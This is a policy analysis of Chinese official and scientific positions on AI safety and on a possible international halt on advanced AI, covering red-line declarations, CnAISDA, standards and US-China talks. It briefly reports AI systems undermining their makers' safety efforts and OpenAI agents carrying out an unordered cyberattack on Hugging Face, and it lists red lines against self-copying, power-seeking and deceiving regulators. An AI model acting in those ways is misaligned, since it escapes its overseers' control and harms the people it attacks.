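The Foreign Ministry published its Global AI Governance Initiative that October, and officials still treat it as the basis of Chinese policy. Deputy foreign minister Ma (2025) summarised its opening, which describes "huge opportunities alongside unpredictable risks and challenges" and calls AI governance a common task for all countries. The Initiative supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. It states that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or political system, and opposes attempts by exclusive groups to hold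 other countries back. MIRI's memo quotes the passages on risk and the institution, but not those on equal rights and exclusive groups.

In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned the World Economic Forum in Davos that if "reckless competition among countries" continued, the world would meet a "gray rhino", a Chinese policy term for a large and obvious danger that people ignore. Ding sat on the seven-member committee that heads the party, so he far outranked Zhang. He said China stood ready to help draw up robust rules under the UN. Like advocates of a halt, Ding treated the race itself as a danger, but he didn't offer to slow down China's part in it. The day before the speech, DeepSeek had released R1, the model that made the company famous.

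In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that countries should agree on a global framework for AI governance as soon as possible. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, released the same month, calls for "a widely recognized safety governance framework", but much of it is about spreading AI through new infrastructure, open-source communities and help for developing countries.

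### Xi in Shanghai, July 2026

On 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping opened the same annual conference in person for the first time. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) made four main points, beginning with innovation and openness, followed by safety. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". In the next sentence, he said that countries should also "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and should not put one country's security above that of others. Near the end, he said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

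Chinese officials usually complain of "overstretching" national security when the United States restricts Chinese companies. In July 2026, for example, Washington banned imports of humanoid robots, most of which are made in China. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China firmly opposed the United States "overstretching the concept of national security" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on July 29, 2026*). In AI, the obvious target of this complaint is American chip controls.

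Xi was therefore asking for stronger protection against AI and fewer American measures against China. These requests are consistent from Beijing's point of view, but they would be hard to combine in a halt. If the halt were enforced through chips, China would have to accept, and help run, a stricter version of the policy Xi condemned.

He wants countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", which creates another difficulty because nobody can shut down a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

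The warning about loss of control still seems to be a real change. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control in connection with AI. He had used the phrase about future technologies in general in January, at a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group notes that Chinese leaders used to put safety at the bottom of their AI speeches or mention it briefly in a catch-all. She sees the new emphasis as a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". She writes that when Chinese models were well behind, officials considered the safety of the underlying models a distant problem and thought it enough to regulate how companies used them.

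Xi may also follow the speech with stricter rules at home. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expects more pre-release testing of models and tighter limits on what Chinese companies can release. For now, according to Lu, China imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models.

### What "loss of control" can mean in Chinese

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has pointed out that people in China define "loss of control" in many different ways, according to the Center for American Progress. Arcesati finds a similar problem with the older term "controllable" (可控), which Chinese AI policy has used for years. It can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology over foreign technology.

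Arcesati thinks that when Xi spoke of "loss of control" (失控), he probably meant AI systems going wrong. But an essay published the day before his speech in the party's main theory journal used a broader idea of human control, which included preserving people's judgement and power. By that standard, people who let chatbots do their thinking have lost some control even if the chatbots always work as intended. She adds that it isn't clear whether Chinese leaders share safety researchers' worry about alignment, which is that a capable system might pursue goals its makers didn't intend.

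Sun Xiaobo, who coordinates AI affairs at the Foreign Ministry, gave a more practical account in August in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development* (Sun, 2026). He repeated Xi's line about human control, but his example was that some models can reportedly attack critical infrastructure, and he wanted countries to prevent "abuses and malicious use". That is mainly a worry about people misusing AI, which countries could address without a halt by improving cyber defences and limiting access.

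For the phrase to support a halt, negotiators would first have to agree on its narrow meaning, which is AI that people can't stop. They would then have to agree that present methods can't ensure people could stop a superintelligence.

### Development, equality and the United Nations

Sun also uses phrases that recur in almost every Chinese speech on AI. He calls development and security "the two wings of a bird" and says countries should neglect neither. In practice, this means Beijing treats access to AI as something poorer countries are owed, and it will see a rule that slows AI down as harmful to them as well as to itself. Sun says AI should respect the sovereignty of all countries, and he rejects a "law of the jungle" under which a few countries or companies monopolise AI resources.

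Chinese officials also want the UN at the centre of global AI governance. Sun calls it the "main channel". The UN suits China, which holds a veto in the Security Council and can usually win many votes from developing countries in the General Assembly.

A halt wouldn't necessarily conflict with any of this. A ban that applied to everyone would treat countries equally, and China could still help other countries use existing models in hospitals and weather forecasting. But a freeze that left the United States ahead, or a coalition that refused to sell chips to outsiders, would break the rule of equal rights as Beijing understands it.

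MIRI's proposed two-member council also looks incompatible with sovereign equality and a leading role for the UN. But China accepts unequal arrangements when it is on the privileged side, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises it as one of five nuclear powers. In June 2026 a commentary in People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, said that China and the United States should work together on governing AI because they are the two major AI powers. Tian, in *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*, reports that the commentary also attacked American limits on investment, chip exports and cloud computing. Beijing's language about equality probably wouldn't stop it from making a deal with Washington alone, but it would want a way to present the deal to other countries.

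### The World AI Cooperation Organization

At the Shanghai conference, China also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it had proposed a year earlier. Twenty-nine countries from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe signed the founding agreement, according to the Chinese foreign ministry in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 20, 2026*. The United States is therefore not a founding member.

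Xi called WAICO a response to "the call of the Global South", meaning the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. In the same speech, he promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, new cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. These measures don't limit what AI systems anyone may build.

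China presents the organisation as a supplement to the UN. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, spoke at the same opening ceremony and thanked China for bringing the participants together. In his speech, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity* (2026), he said that AI could become one of humanity's greatest risks as well as its greatest opportunity. American analysts mostly see WAICO as a rival to Western institutions. The Center for American Progress calls it Beijing's answer to Pax Silica, the Trump administration's initiative on international AI supply chains. Schaefer considers it a way to get developing countries to depend on Chinese AI, and she won't believe it is gaining ground until a broader range of countries joins.

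If Washington and Beijing had already agreed on limits, China could use WAICO to bring in countries that distrust American institutions. WAICO can't replace that agreement, because the United States, which has the most advanced models, isn't a member.

### Two conditions for talks

The most specific Chinese statement about limits on AI came from the social media account Yuyuantantian. On 30 August 2026, ahead of planned talks between the US and Chinese governments, the account posted an attack on Anthropic and terms for the talks. China's state broadcaster, CCTV, runs the account, and officials often use it to signal policy thinking, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*.

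The post demanded that the two sides separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and that all participants draw the line together. It also demanded that the United States prove that any rules work on its own companies before asking China to restrict models or disclose risks. In the translation quoted by the Center for American Progress, it suggested that Washington investigate those companies and have third parties audit them.

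The Center thinks the United States has already done most of this. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier developers starting in January 2028. The White House accord, signed a month after the post, also calls for outside auditors. But the accord is voluntary, so Beijing could fairly say that it proves little about whether rules work.

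The demand to separate threats from competition makes sense for a narrow agreement, because a model that helps people make a biological weapon is dangerous whoever sells it. The Center quotes a Chinese proposal, apparently from the same post, for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. The demand is harder to meet in a halt, which would ban all more capable general AI, including models that companies want to build for ordinary commercial reasons. Advocates of a halt believe that competition to build AI this capable is itself the threat. If Beijing insists on separating the two, it could accept rules on hacking and weapons while rejecting a halt as an attack on Chinese industry.

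### The reaction to calls for a slowdown

Amodei published his proposal for a slowdown two weeks after the post, along with requests that no Chinese government would welcome. Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also wanted Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad.

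On 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question about the essay. In the English version from Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), he said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve no one's interest. Xinhua, the state news agency, introduced this as a reaction to company leaders who wanted to slow AI down, which makes Guo seem to dismiss their fears about the technology.

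The Chinese version gives a different impression. Legal Daily's *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026) quotes Guo as objecting to people who spread "threat narratives" (威胁叙事), and says the question was about American companies that call China's AI a threat to the United States. A Reuters reporter had mentioned both the slowdown and the claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security, according to the Korean outlet OhmyNews' *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가*. Guo was therefore probably rejecting the idea that China is dangerous, not the idea that AI is. Neither outlet quotes him on whether China would slow down.

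Guo came slightly closer to the subject the next day, when he said that no single country or company could produce an effective solution and that the problem needed "true multilateralism", according to OhmyNews. The report concludes that China objects less to a speed limit than to an American company writing it. That is a generous reading, because Guo didn't endorse any speed limit. Chinese policy was also moving towards wider release of AI that week. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*, Guo described Xi's plans for an open-source AI community among the BRICS countries, a group of large developing economies that includes India and Brazil.

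Other officials sounded more worried. On 13 September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a "security barrier" around AI and for closer supervision of data, algorithms, computing infrastructure, and civilian and military uses, according to Infobae's *China se opone a narrativas de amenaza o confrontación* (2026). But Chen also described AI as a new arena of rivalry between great powers, so he might well want tight control over Chinese developers without wanting them to stop.

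The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute on Beijing's view of the difficulty. If the United States wants China's help with frontier safety while limiting its access to computing power, she asks, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" But the Chinese government hasn't rejected talks. According to OhmyNews, the day after American agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation, the Commerce Ministry threatened to retaliate against any action over the accusation but also said it was ready for constructive discussions on AI between equals.

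### How much a statement commits China to

Readers can judge statements like these by how senior the speaker is, who the audience is, whether the statement names a limit, and whether that limit would bind China or require it to give anything up. The speaker's rank shows how close the statement is to settled policy. A warning to party officials at home is more likely to be sincere than the same warning to foreigners, because it has less diplomatic use. But the content matters more for a halt, because China would have to accept a limit on itself and give something up.

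| Statement | Speaker | Main audience | Does it name a limit? | Would it bind China? | Cost to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, July 2023 | UN ambassador | Foreign governments | An ability to stop AI, but no point at which to stop | Only as part of a duty on everyone | None |
| Ding, January 2025 | Vice premier | Foreign business and political leaders | No | Only if the UN agrees on rules | None so far |
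| Xi, July 2026 | President and party leader | China and the world | "Human control", with no threshold | Partly, through Chinese law | Some, if new laws delay releases |
| Yuyuantantian, August 2026 | State broadcaster's account | Washington | Possible rules on seriously harmful capabilities | Perhaps, after joint testing | None until American companies comply |

Of the four statements, Xi's speech comes from the most senior official and is the only one that points to new rules inside China. The post comes closest to naming a limit, but Beijing could easily disown it. Neither these four nor the other official statements described here, which run to mid-September 2026, accept a cap on capability, such as a ceiling on training compute or a ban on systems that improve themselves.

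Chinese leaders have named specific limits on issues other than AI. In September 2020, Xi told the UN General Assembly that China aimed to have its carbon dioxide emissions peak before 2030 and to reach carbon neutrality before 2060, which implied enormous costs. He said this while the United States was leaving the Paris climate agreement, so he did not wait for the United States to act first. An equally strong statement on AI would be a promise that no Chinese company will train a model above a stated size.

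The comparison with climate targets is imperfect, because China's solar panel and battery makers stood to gain from those targets, while its AI companies would lose from a halt. The lack of a cap doesn't prove that Beijing would refuse one, since Washington hasn't formally proposed it. But anyone who expects China to accept a halt is predicting a change in its position.

### Promising signals or diplomacy

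MIRI sees the record as evidence that China wants "to coordinate on the problem of AI". Beijing has asked for international rules repeatedly over several years, at increasingly senior levels, and names loss of human control as one reason. An American official who says that China will never discuss the subject is ignoring much of what its leaders have said.

But the memo makes the record look better than it is. It quotes Xi's passage on human control and stops just before the sentence on overstretching national security. Five of its 12 entries are about Chinese academics or China's AI safety institute. Scientists in China, as elsewhere, have gone much further than their government.

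Sceptics think that Beijing is mainly courting developing countries. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, writes that it openly recruited friends outside the West at the Shanghai conference. Warnings about AI help with this because they make China look responsible while American companies are losing control of their agents and Trump is dismissing regulation. Lu points out that as Chinese models catch up, the country's leaders have more reason to show that they share foreign customers' concerns. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or merely opportunistic. Carnegie Endowment (2024) described China's leaders as "acutely concerned" about falling further behind the United States, which gives them a reason to talk about safety without slowing down.

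This account explains the offers of training and the founding of WAICO better than MIRI's does, but it is less good at explaining what officials say at home. Xi raised loss of control at a Politburo study session, of which outsiders see only a summary. A few days before the Shanghai speech, he also gave AI safety more attention than usual at a national science and technology conference. Neither audience had much to do with the Global South. So the leadership probably worries about AI to some extent and also finds the worry useful abroad. Neither motive has yet led it to offer to limit Chinese AI development.

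Beijing's treatment of open-weight models could soon provide better evidence. Media reports suggest that it may restrict foreign access to some of them, though Arcesati says the reason could as easily be fear of leaking Chinese know-how as fear of the models themselves. If the government also withheld a powerful model from Chinese users because tests had shown it was dangerous, it would be giving up sales and influence for safety. Neither fear of leaking know-how to foreigners nor a wish to please developing countries, which want the models, could explain that decision.

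## Chinese scientists' red lines and their influence on policy

Some of China's best-known computer scientists have asked for international limits on what AI systems may do, but the country's leaders haven't. At least two of these scientists have signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Advocates of a halt hope these signatures mean Beijing could be persuaded, because several signatories advise the government.

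Four names come up repeatedly. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Zhang Ya-Qin, also at Tsinghua, is a former president of the internet company Baidu. Xue Lan runs a Tsinghua institute on AI governance and is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The four haven't all signed the same texts, and some of the texts contain much stronger demands than others.

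### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yao and Zhang founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The second meeting took place in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, and 24 experts signed its statement, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they drew five red lines. An AI system should never:

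- be able to copy or improve itself unless people have expressly approved this and helped with it, and the same goes for creating new systems at least as capable
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
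- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

These red lines wouldn't necessarily prevent superintelligence. A company could build it without crossing the first line if its staff approved every step of the work. But the signatories also wanted developers to prove that their systems would stay within the limits, for example through rigorous testing, "quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". If nobody could prove this for systems above some level of ability, a government that strictly enforced the requirement would in effect halt their development.

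The signatories also asked governments to start registering large training runs immediately, and to let companies sell abroad only if an international audit found their home country's rules strict enough. They wanted developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Nobody has implemented these measures worldwide, and AI systems have since come close to some of the red lines. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in a cyberattack that nobody had ordered, though it is debatable whether the harm was serious enough to cross a red line.

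The next two dialogues added details. In Venice in September 2024, participants called for "early-warning thresholds", levels of ability at which a model may be nearing a red line. Once a model passed a threshold, states could require independent experts to approve the developer's safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe) before training continued. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also proposes that states eventually agree on a regime to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks, which is the closest the early dialogues came to calling for a halt.

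A statement signed in Shanghai in July 2025 addressed deception by AI systems. The signatories said that some systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' safety efforts. They asked for mandatory safety checks before and after release, and for red lines that an international body could help to verify.

The fifth dialogue, held in London in April 2026, focused on the misuse of AI. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), participants warned that people with little technical skill would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and that biological misuse would follow soon after. They asked states to protect critical infrastructure and strengthen the safeguards on frontier models. They mentioned loss of control only as one of the broader challenges.

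### Calls for a treaty and a prohibition

In September 2025, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, two non-profit groups, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including all four of the Chinese scientists. The call urges governments to reach a political agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers deliberately endorse no particular red lines and leave the choice to later talks between scientists and diplomats. That made the call easier to sign, but it means a signature doesn't show which limits the signer would accept.

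The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence followed in October 2025 and is the only one of these texts that asks for a prohibition, though it sets conditions for lifting it. Yao and Zhang both signed, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. Even this statement can be read mildly. The organisers' press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes Russell, who also signed, as calling it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

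| Text | Yao | Zeng | Xue | Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS Oxford, October 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| IDAIS Beijing, March 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| IDAIS Venice, September 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lists differ |
| IDAIS Shanghai, July 2025 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Yes | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Yes |
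| IDAIS London, April 2026 | Yes | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Yes |

The first four rows follow the signature lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. That page describes Zhang as a participant in the Venice meeting but omits him from the signatories, while *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page on the research group FAR.AI's website, includes him.

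Zeng and Xue also joined US Senator Bernie Sanders on 29 April 2026 for an online panel on the existential threat of AI, five months before he unveiled his bill to ban superintelligence. According to MIRI, Zeng said that "we do not have scientific evidence" that superintelligence can be kept safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk, or any practical method for doing so. Xue said that existing regional and bilateral agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be. Zeng's remark supports the premise of a halt, and he had already signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the largest models. Xue was arguing for better coordination, which many opponents of a halt would also accept.

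In May 2026, Yao, Xue and Zhang served on the steering committee of a scientific exchange on AI safety in Singapore. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) notes that contributors express their own views, not necessarily those of their institutions. The same caution applies to the other declarations.

### What the state's tolerance means

The Chinese Communist Party doesn't usually let prominent people campaign in public against its policies, so it matters that these scientists have kept their positions. In June 2024, three months after the Beijing red lines, Xi Jinping sent Yao a public letter praising his work. The next month Yao told the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's main annual AI event, "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." Senior officials attended the conference, so he wasn't speaking only to foreigners.

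Two state-backed institutions, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Zeng's institute, also endorsed the Global Call. Evidently, Chinese scientists can discuss extinction and loss of control openly, and the leadership doesn't consider the subject disloyal.

However, the party has little reason to object to these declarations. They address every country and don't criticise Chinese policy, and American companies have the most advanced models. A better test of the party's tolerance would be a campaign by Chinese scientists to stop a particular Chinese company from training its next model, but none of the declarations goes that far.

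### How scientists reach the government

In the United States, technology executives often dominate debates about AI policy. In China, executives have less freedom to do this, and academics fill the government's advisory bodies, according to *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024). Sheehan's example is Gao Wen, who runs a major AI laboratory and led a Politburo study session on AI. In 2021, Gao co-wrote a paper arguing that an AI able to keep improving itself would bring catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures. But scientists with this kind of access don't all agree. At the 2024 conference where Yao gave his warning, Gao described human-level AI as a distant possibility.

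Xue has had the clearest effect on an official text. He chaired an expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology that published ethical norms for AI in September 2021, including one to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Zeng sits on the same committee. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that intellectuals help to inspire and frame Chinese policy, and that not all of it comes from Xi.

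After the Beijing and Shanghai dialogues, the scientists presented their statements to senior officials and company executives. IDAIS reports that officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines. But this is the organisers' own account, and it doesn't name the officials or anything they promised to do.

#### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025, this group of advisers gained its own institution, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It launched at an event during the Paris AI summit, although MIRI's memo puts its founding in June. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, uses interviews and Chinese documents to trace CnAISDA's origins to several years of work by a small group that included Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu Ying, a former deputy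 foreign minister. When Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, the group saw an opportunity for China to have one too. By late 2024, bodies in Beijing and Shanghai were competing for the role.

The result was a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research bodies under the industry ministry, so the government did not have to choose among them. The network's main job is to represent China in talks abroad. When Singer and colleagues wrote their study, it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. Its website was only in English. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name and after it in the Chinese one.

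Fu has said that CnAISDA was "established with government support". Singer and colleagues find the claim credible but couldn't determine which part of the government supports the network or what authority it has. They suggest the backer might be the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency. They think Beijing backed the network mainly because it wanted a place in international discussions, although the scientists' own concern appears genuine. CnAISDA may be a good way for American researchers to find Chinese counterparts, but it is unclear whether it can make commitments for the state.

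#### Technical standards

Standards bodies offer the most practical way to turn scientists' warnings into rules for companies, because Chinese regulators rely on these bodies' documents to decide what developers must test. Two employees of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, signed the Shanghai statement. The academy helps run an industry alliance through which 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have made safety commitments. The idea came partly from similar pledges that companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and the Chinese commitments are also voluntary.

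The most important document of this kind is the AI Safety Governance Framework. China's national cybersecurity standards committee published the first version in September 2024. Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This version sorts risks into those that come from the technology itself, those that come from its use, and wider effects on society. It proposes grading risks by what a system is used for, how capable it is and how widely people use it, and adds preventing loss of control to the basic principles.

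### Comparing the texts

Several official or semi-official documents resemble the scientists' statements.

| Subject | Scientists' text | Official or semi-official text |
|---|---|---|
| Self-copying and power | Beijing, March 2024: AI must not be able to copy itself without human approval, or unduly increase its power | Governance Framework, September 2024: AI might in future copy itself, gather resources and try to take control from people |
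| Weapons | Beijing, March 2024: AI must not substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction | Governance Framework, both versions: AI might help people obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons |
| Dangerous models | Beijing, March 2024: governments need "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models" | CnAISDA, February 2025: the world should be able "to curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models" |
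| Early warning | Venice, September 2024: ability levels that trigger stricter checks | Politburo study session, April 2025: systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response |
| Human control | Beijing, March 2024: no self-copying or self-improvement without human approval | Ethical norms, September 2021: AI always under human control |

The closest match is between IDAIS and CnAISDA. CnAISDA's founding document, which Singer and colleagues reproduce, also calls for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines", a phrase from the Venice statement. But this is mostly the same people repeating themselves. Xue's institute and another that Yao heads hosted the event where CnAISDA presented the document. The Chinese version is also weaker than the English one. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while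 the Chinese version calls only for early warnings about such systems, without thresholds.

The Governance Framework is better evidence of influence, because it comes from a regulator's own standards process. The first version appeared six months after the Beijing statement and also covers self-copying and the pursuit of power. But it treats these as risks and recommends precautions, whereas the scientists said AI must never be able to do them. A developer that managed the risk could follow the Framework and still build a system that can copy itself. The Framework also has no penalties for companies that ignore it.

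The order of events weakens some other claims of influence. The 2021 norms on human control came two and a half years before the Beijing red lines. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the phrase in October 2023, shortly before the first dialogue issued its statement. Version 2.0 of the Framework came out a week before the Global Call. In these cases Chinese officials can't have copied the declarations, but Xue's role in the 2021 norms suggests that scientists can influence official wording through their advisory posts at home.

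The officials might have reached similar wording without these scientists. Worries about AI copying itself or seeking power were common in Western research well before 2024. Sheehan thinks party leaders mostly meant national control over the technology when they called for "controllable" AI. Chinese governments also promise monitoring, early warning and emergency response for floods and epidemics.

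In July 2024, the Third Plenum, a meeting at which Communist Party leaders set long-term economic and social policy, called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The plenum's document listed these systems next to food safety, drug safety and biosecurity, which suggests that the leaders had large-scale disasters in mind. But the official explanation of the document covered jobs, privacy and international norms, and didn't mention AI escaping control.

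The scientists have probably helped make the risk a respectable topic in Beijing and supplied some of the language used to discuss it. But none of these documents limits how capable Chinese developers' systems may be or how much computing power they may use. China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, require safety assessments that focus mainly on politically sensitive content.

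### What regulators and companies put first

Unlike the declarations, China's economic policy promotes rapid AI adoption. In August 2025, three weeks before version 2.0 of the Framework, the State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for over 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. Existing AI could meet many of these targets, so they don't rule out limits on the most dangerous systems. But officials have no numerical targets for restraining AI. Sheehan notes that Chinese policy advisers often repeat an old party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

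*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) collects the impressions of four analysts who visited China in July 2026 or studied its policy. Alvin Wang Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. He found that the leading laboratories treat safety as compliance and give loss of control little priority, though some safety institutes are paying more attention to it. Several people told him that American chip controls make this worse, because companies short of computing power are more likely to test less thoroughly. That may be true, but Chinese companies also have an interest in saying it.

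Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, is more hopeful. He writes that China has accepted that frontier AI needs dedicated safety institutions and now debates only how to divide the work between them. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has built tools to test hundreds of abilities in leading models, while groups in Beijing study which risks deserve testing. One safety researcher joked to him that Xi's remarks on safety at the conference "could have been written by me". Yet Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can legally demand access to a company's model before release, or that a bad result would stop the release. The laboratory also develops frontier models, so it would be judging its competitors.

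Signing a statement on red lines doesn't always lead to restraint, and open-weight models are the clearest example. The Beijing signatories wanted governments to be able to stop dangerous models from spreading, which is impossible once a developer has published the weights. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing statement, and the company, now called Z.ai, also signed the Global Call. It has kept publishing powerful open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 in June 2026. This doesn't break a promise, because the Beijing statement doesn't ban open models and the Global Call doesn't specify any limits. Fu Ying, who also signed the Beijing statement, has defended open models against Bengio's warnings, arguing that openness lets more people find their faults.

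The state encourages this openness. Kristy Loke, another contributor to the WAIC report, considers it a long-term commitment and the centre of Xi's AI strategy. Chinese laboratory leaders told Graylin they had felt no government pressure to close their models, despite press reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions.

Graylin expects proposals about loss of control to have little success with Chinese regulators. He thinks the regulators would be more receptive to joint work against people who use AI for hacking or for biological and chemical weapons. The scientists who met in London three months earlier had put the same dangers first. Their latest requests are therefore more likely to succeed than the 2025 call for a prohibition, but governments could grant all of them without stopping anyone from building more capable AI.

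## What the two governments have agreed so far

By late November 2026, American and Chinese officials had been talking about AI for two and a half years, with long gaps. Both governments had endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and they had agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They had not agreed to limit how capable any AI system may be.

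### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first formal talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after the US secretary of state and China's foreign minister had agreed to them in April. The Foreign Ministry led the Chinese delegation, and the National Security Council and the State Department led the American one, according to World Journal's *落實元首共識* (2026). The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, according to Singer's Carnegie Endowment commentary *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026). The two governments did not hold another round of this dialogue.

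In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and, according to the White House, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that China had never said this before.

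The statement wasn't easy to make, even though no government argues in public for letting AI launch nuclear weapons. According to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Chinese officials tend to distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar wording in international bodies. The statement gives neither country a way to check the other's compliance. It also covers only one use of AI, so both countries could abide by it and still build a superintelligence.

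### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi met in South Korea in 2025 and named AI as a promising area for cooperation, but formal talks didn't resume. Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the main meeting, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), doesn't mention AI. The areas it lists for more cooperation include trade, health, farming and tourism, and it quotes Xi as calling Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries.

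Five days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said the presidents had also discussed AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said he hoped to use such talks to agree on best practices and keep the most advanced models away from non-state actors such as terrorists, a much narrower aim than stopping development.

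At the summit, both governments also announced a relationship of "strategic stability", but they didn't agree on what the phrase meant. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two accounts of the summit, which the White House presents as a set of practical deals and Beijing presents as a doctrine. Xi's definition of stability included keeping competition "within proper limits", which Beijing could cite against American chip controls. Such ambiguity helps two presidents hold a successful summit, but inspectors couldn't enforce a ban whose terms meant different things in Washington and Beijing.

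### Washington, September 2026

Before Xi's return visit, American officials suggested that AI companies in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks involving AI, according to Reuters reporting cited by the Center for American Progress. Chinese state media and commentators were suspicious. Asia Times (2026) reported that some claimed Washington wanted talks only because it feared losing the AI race.

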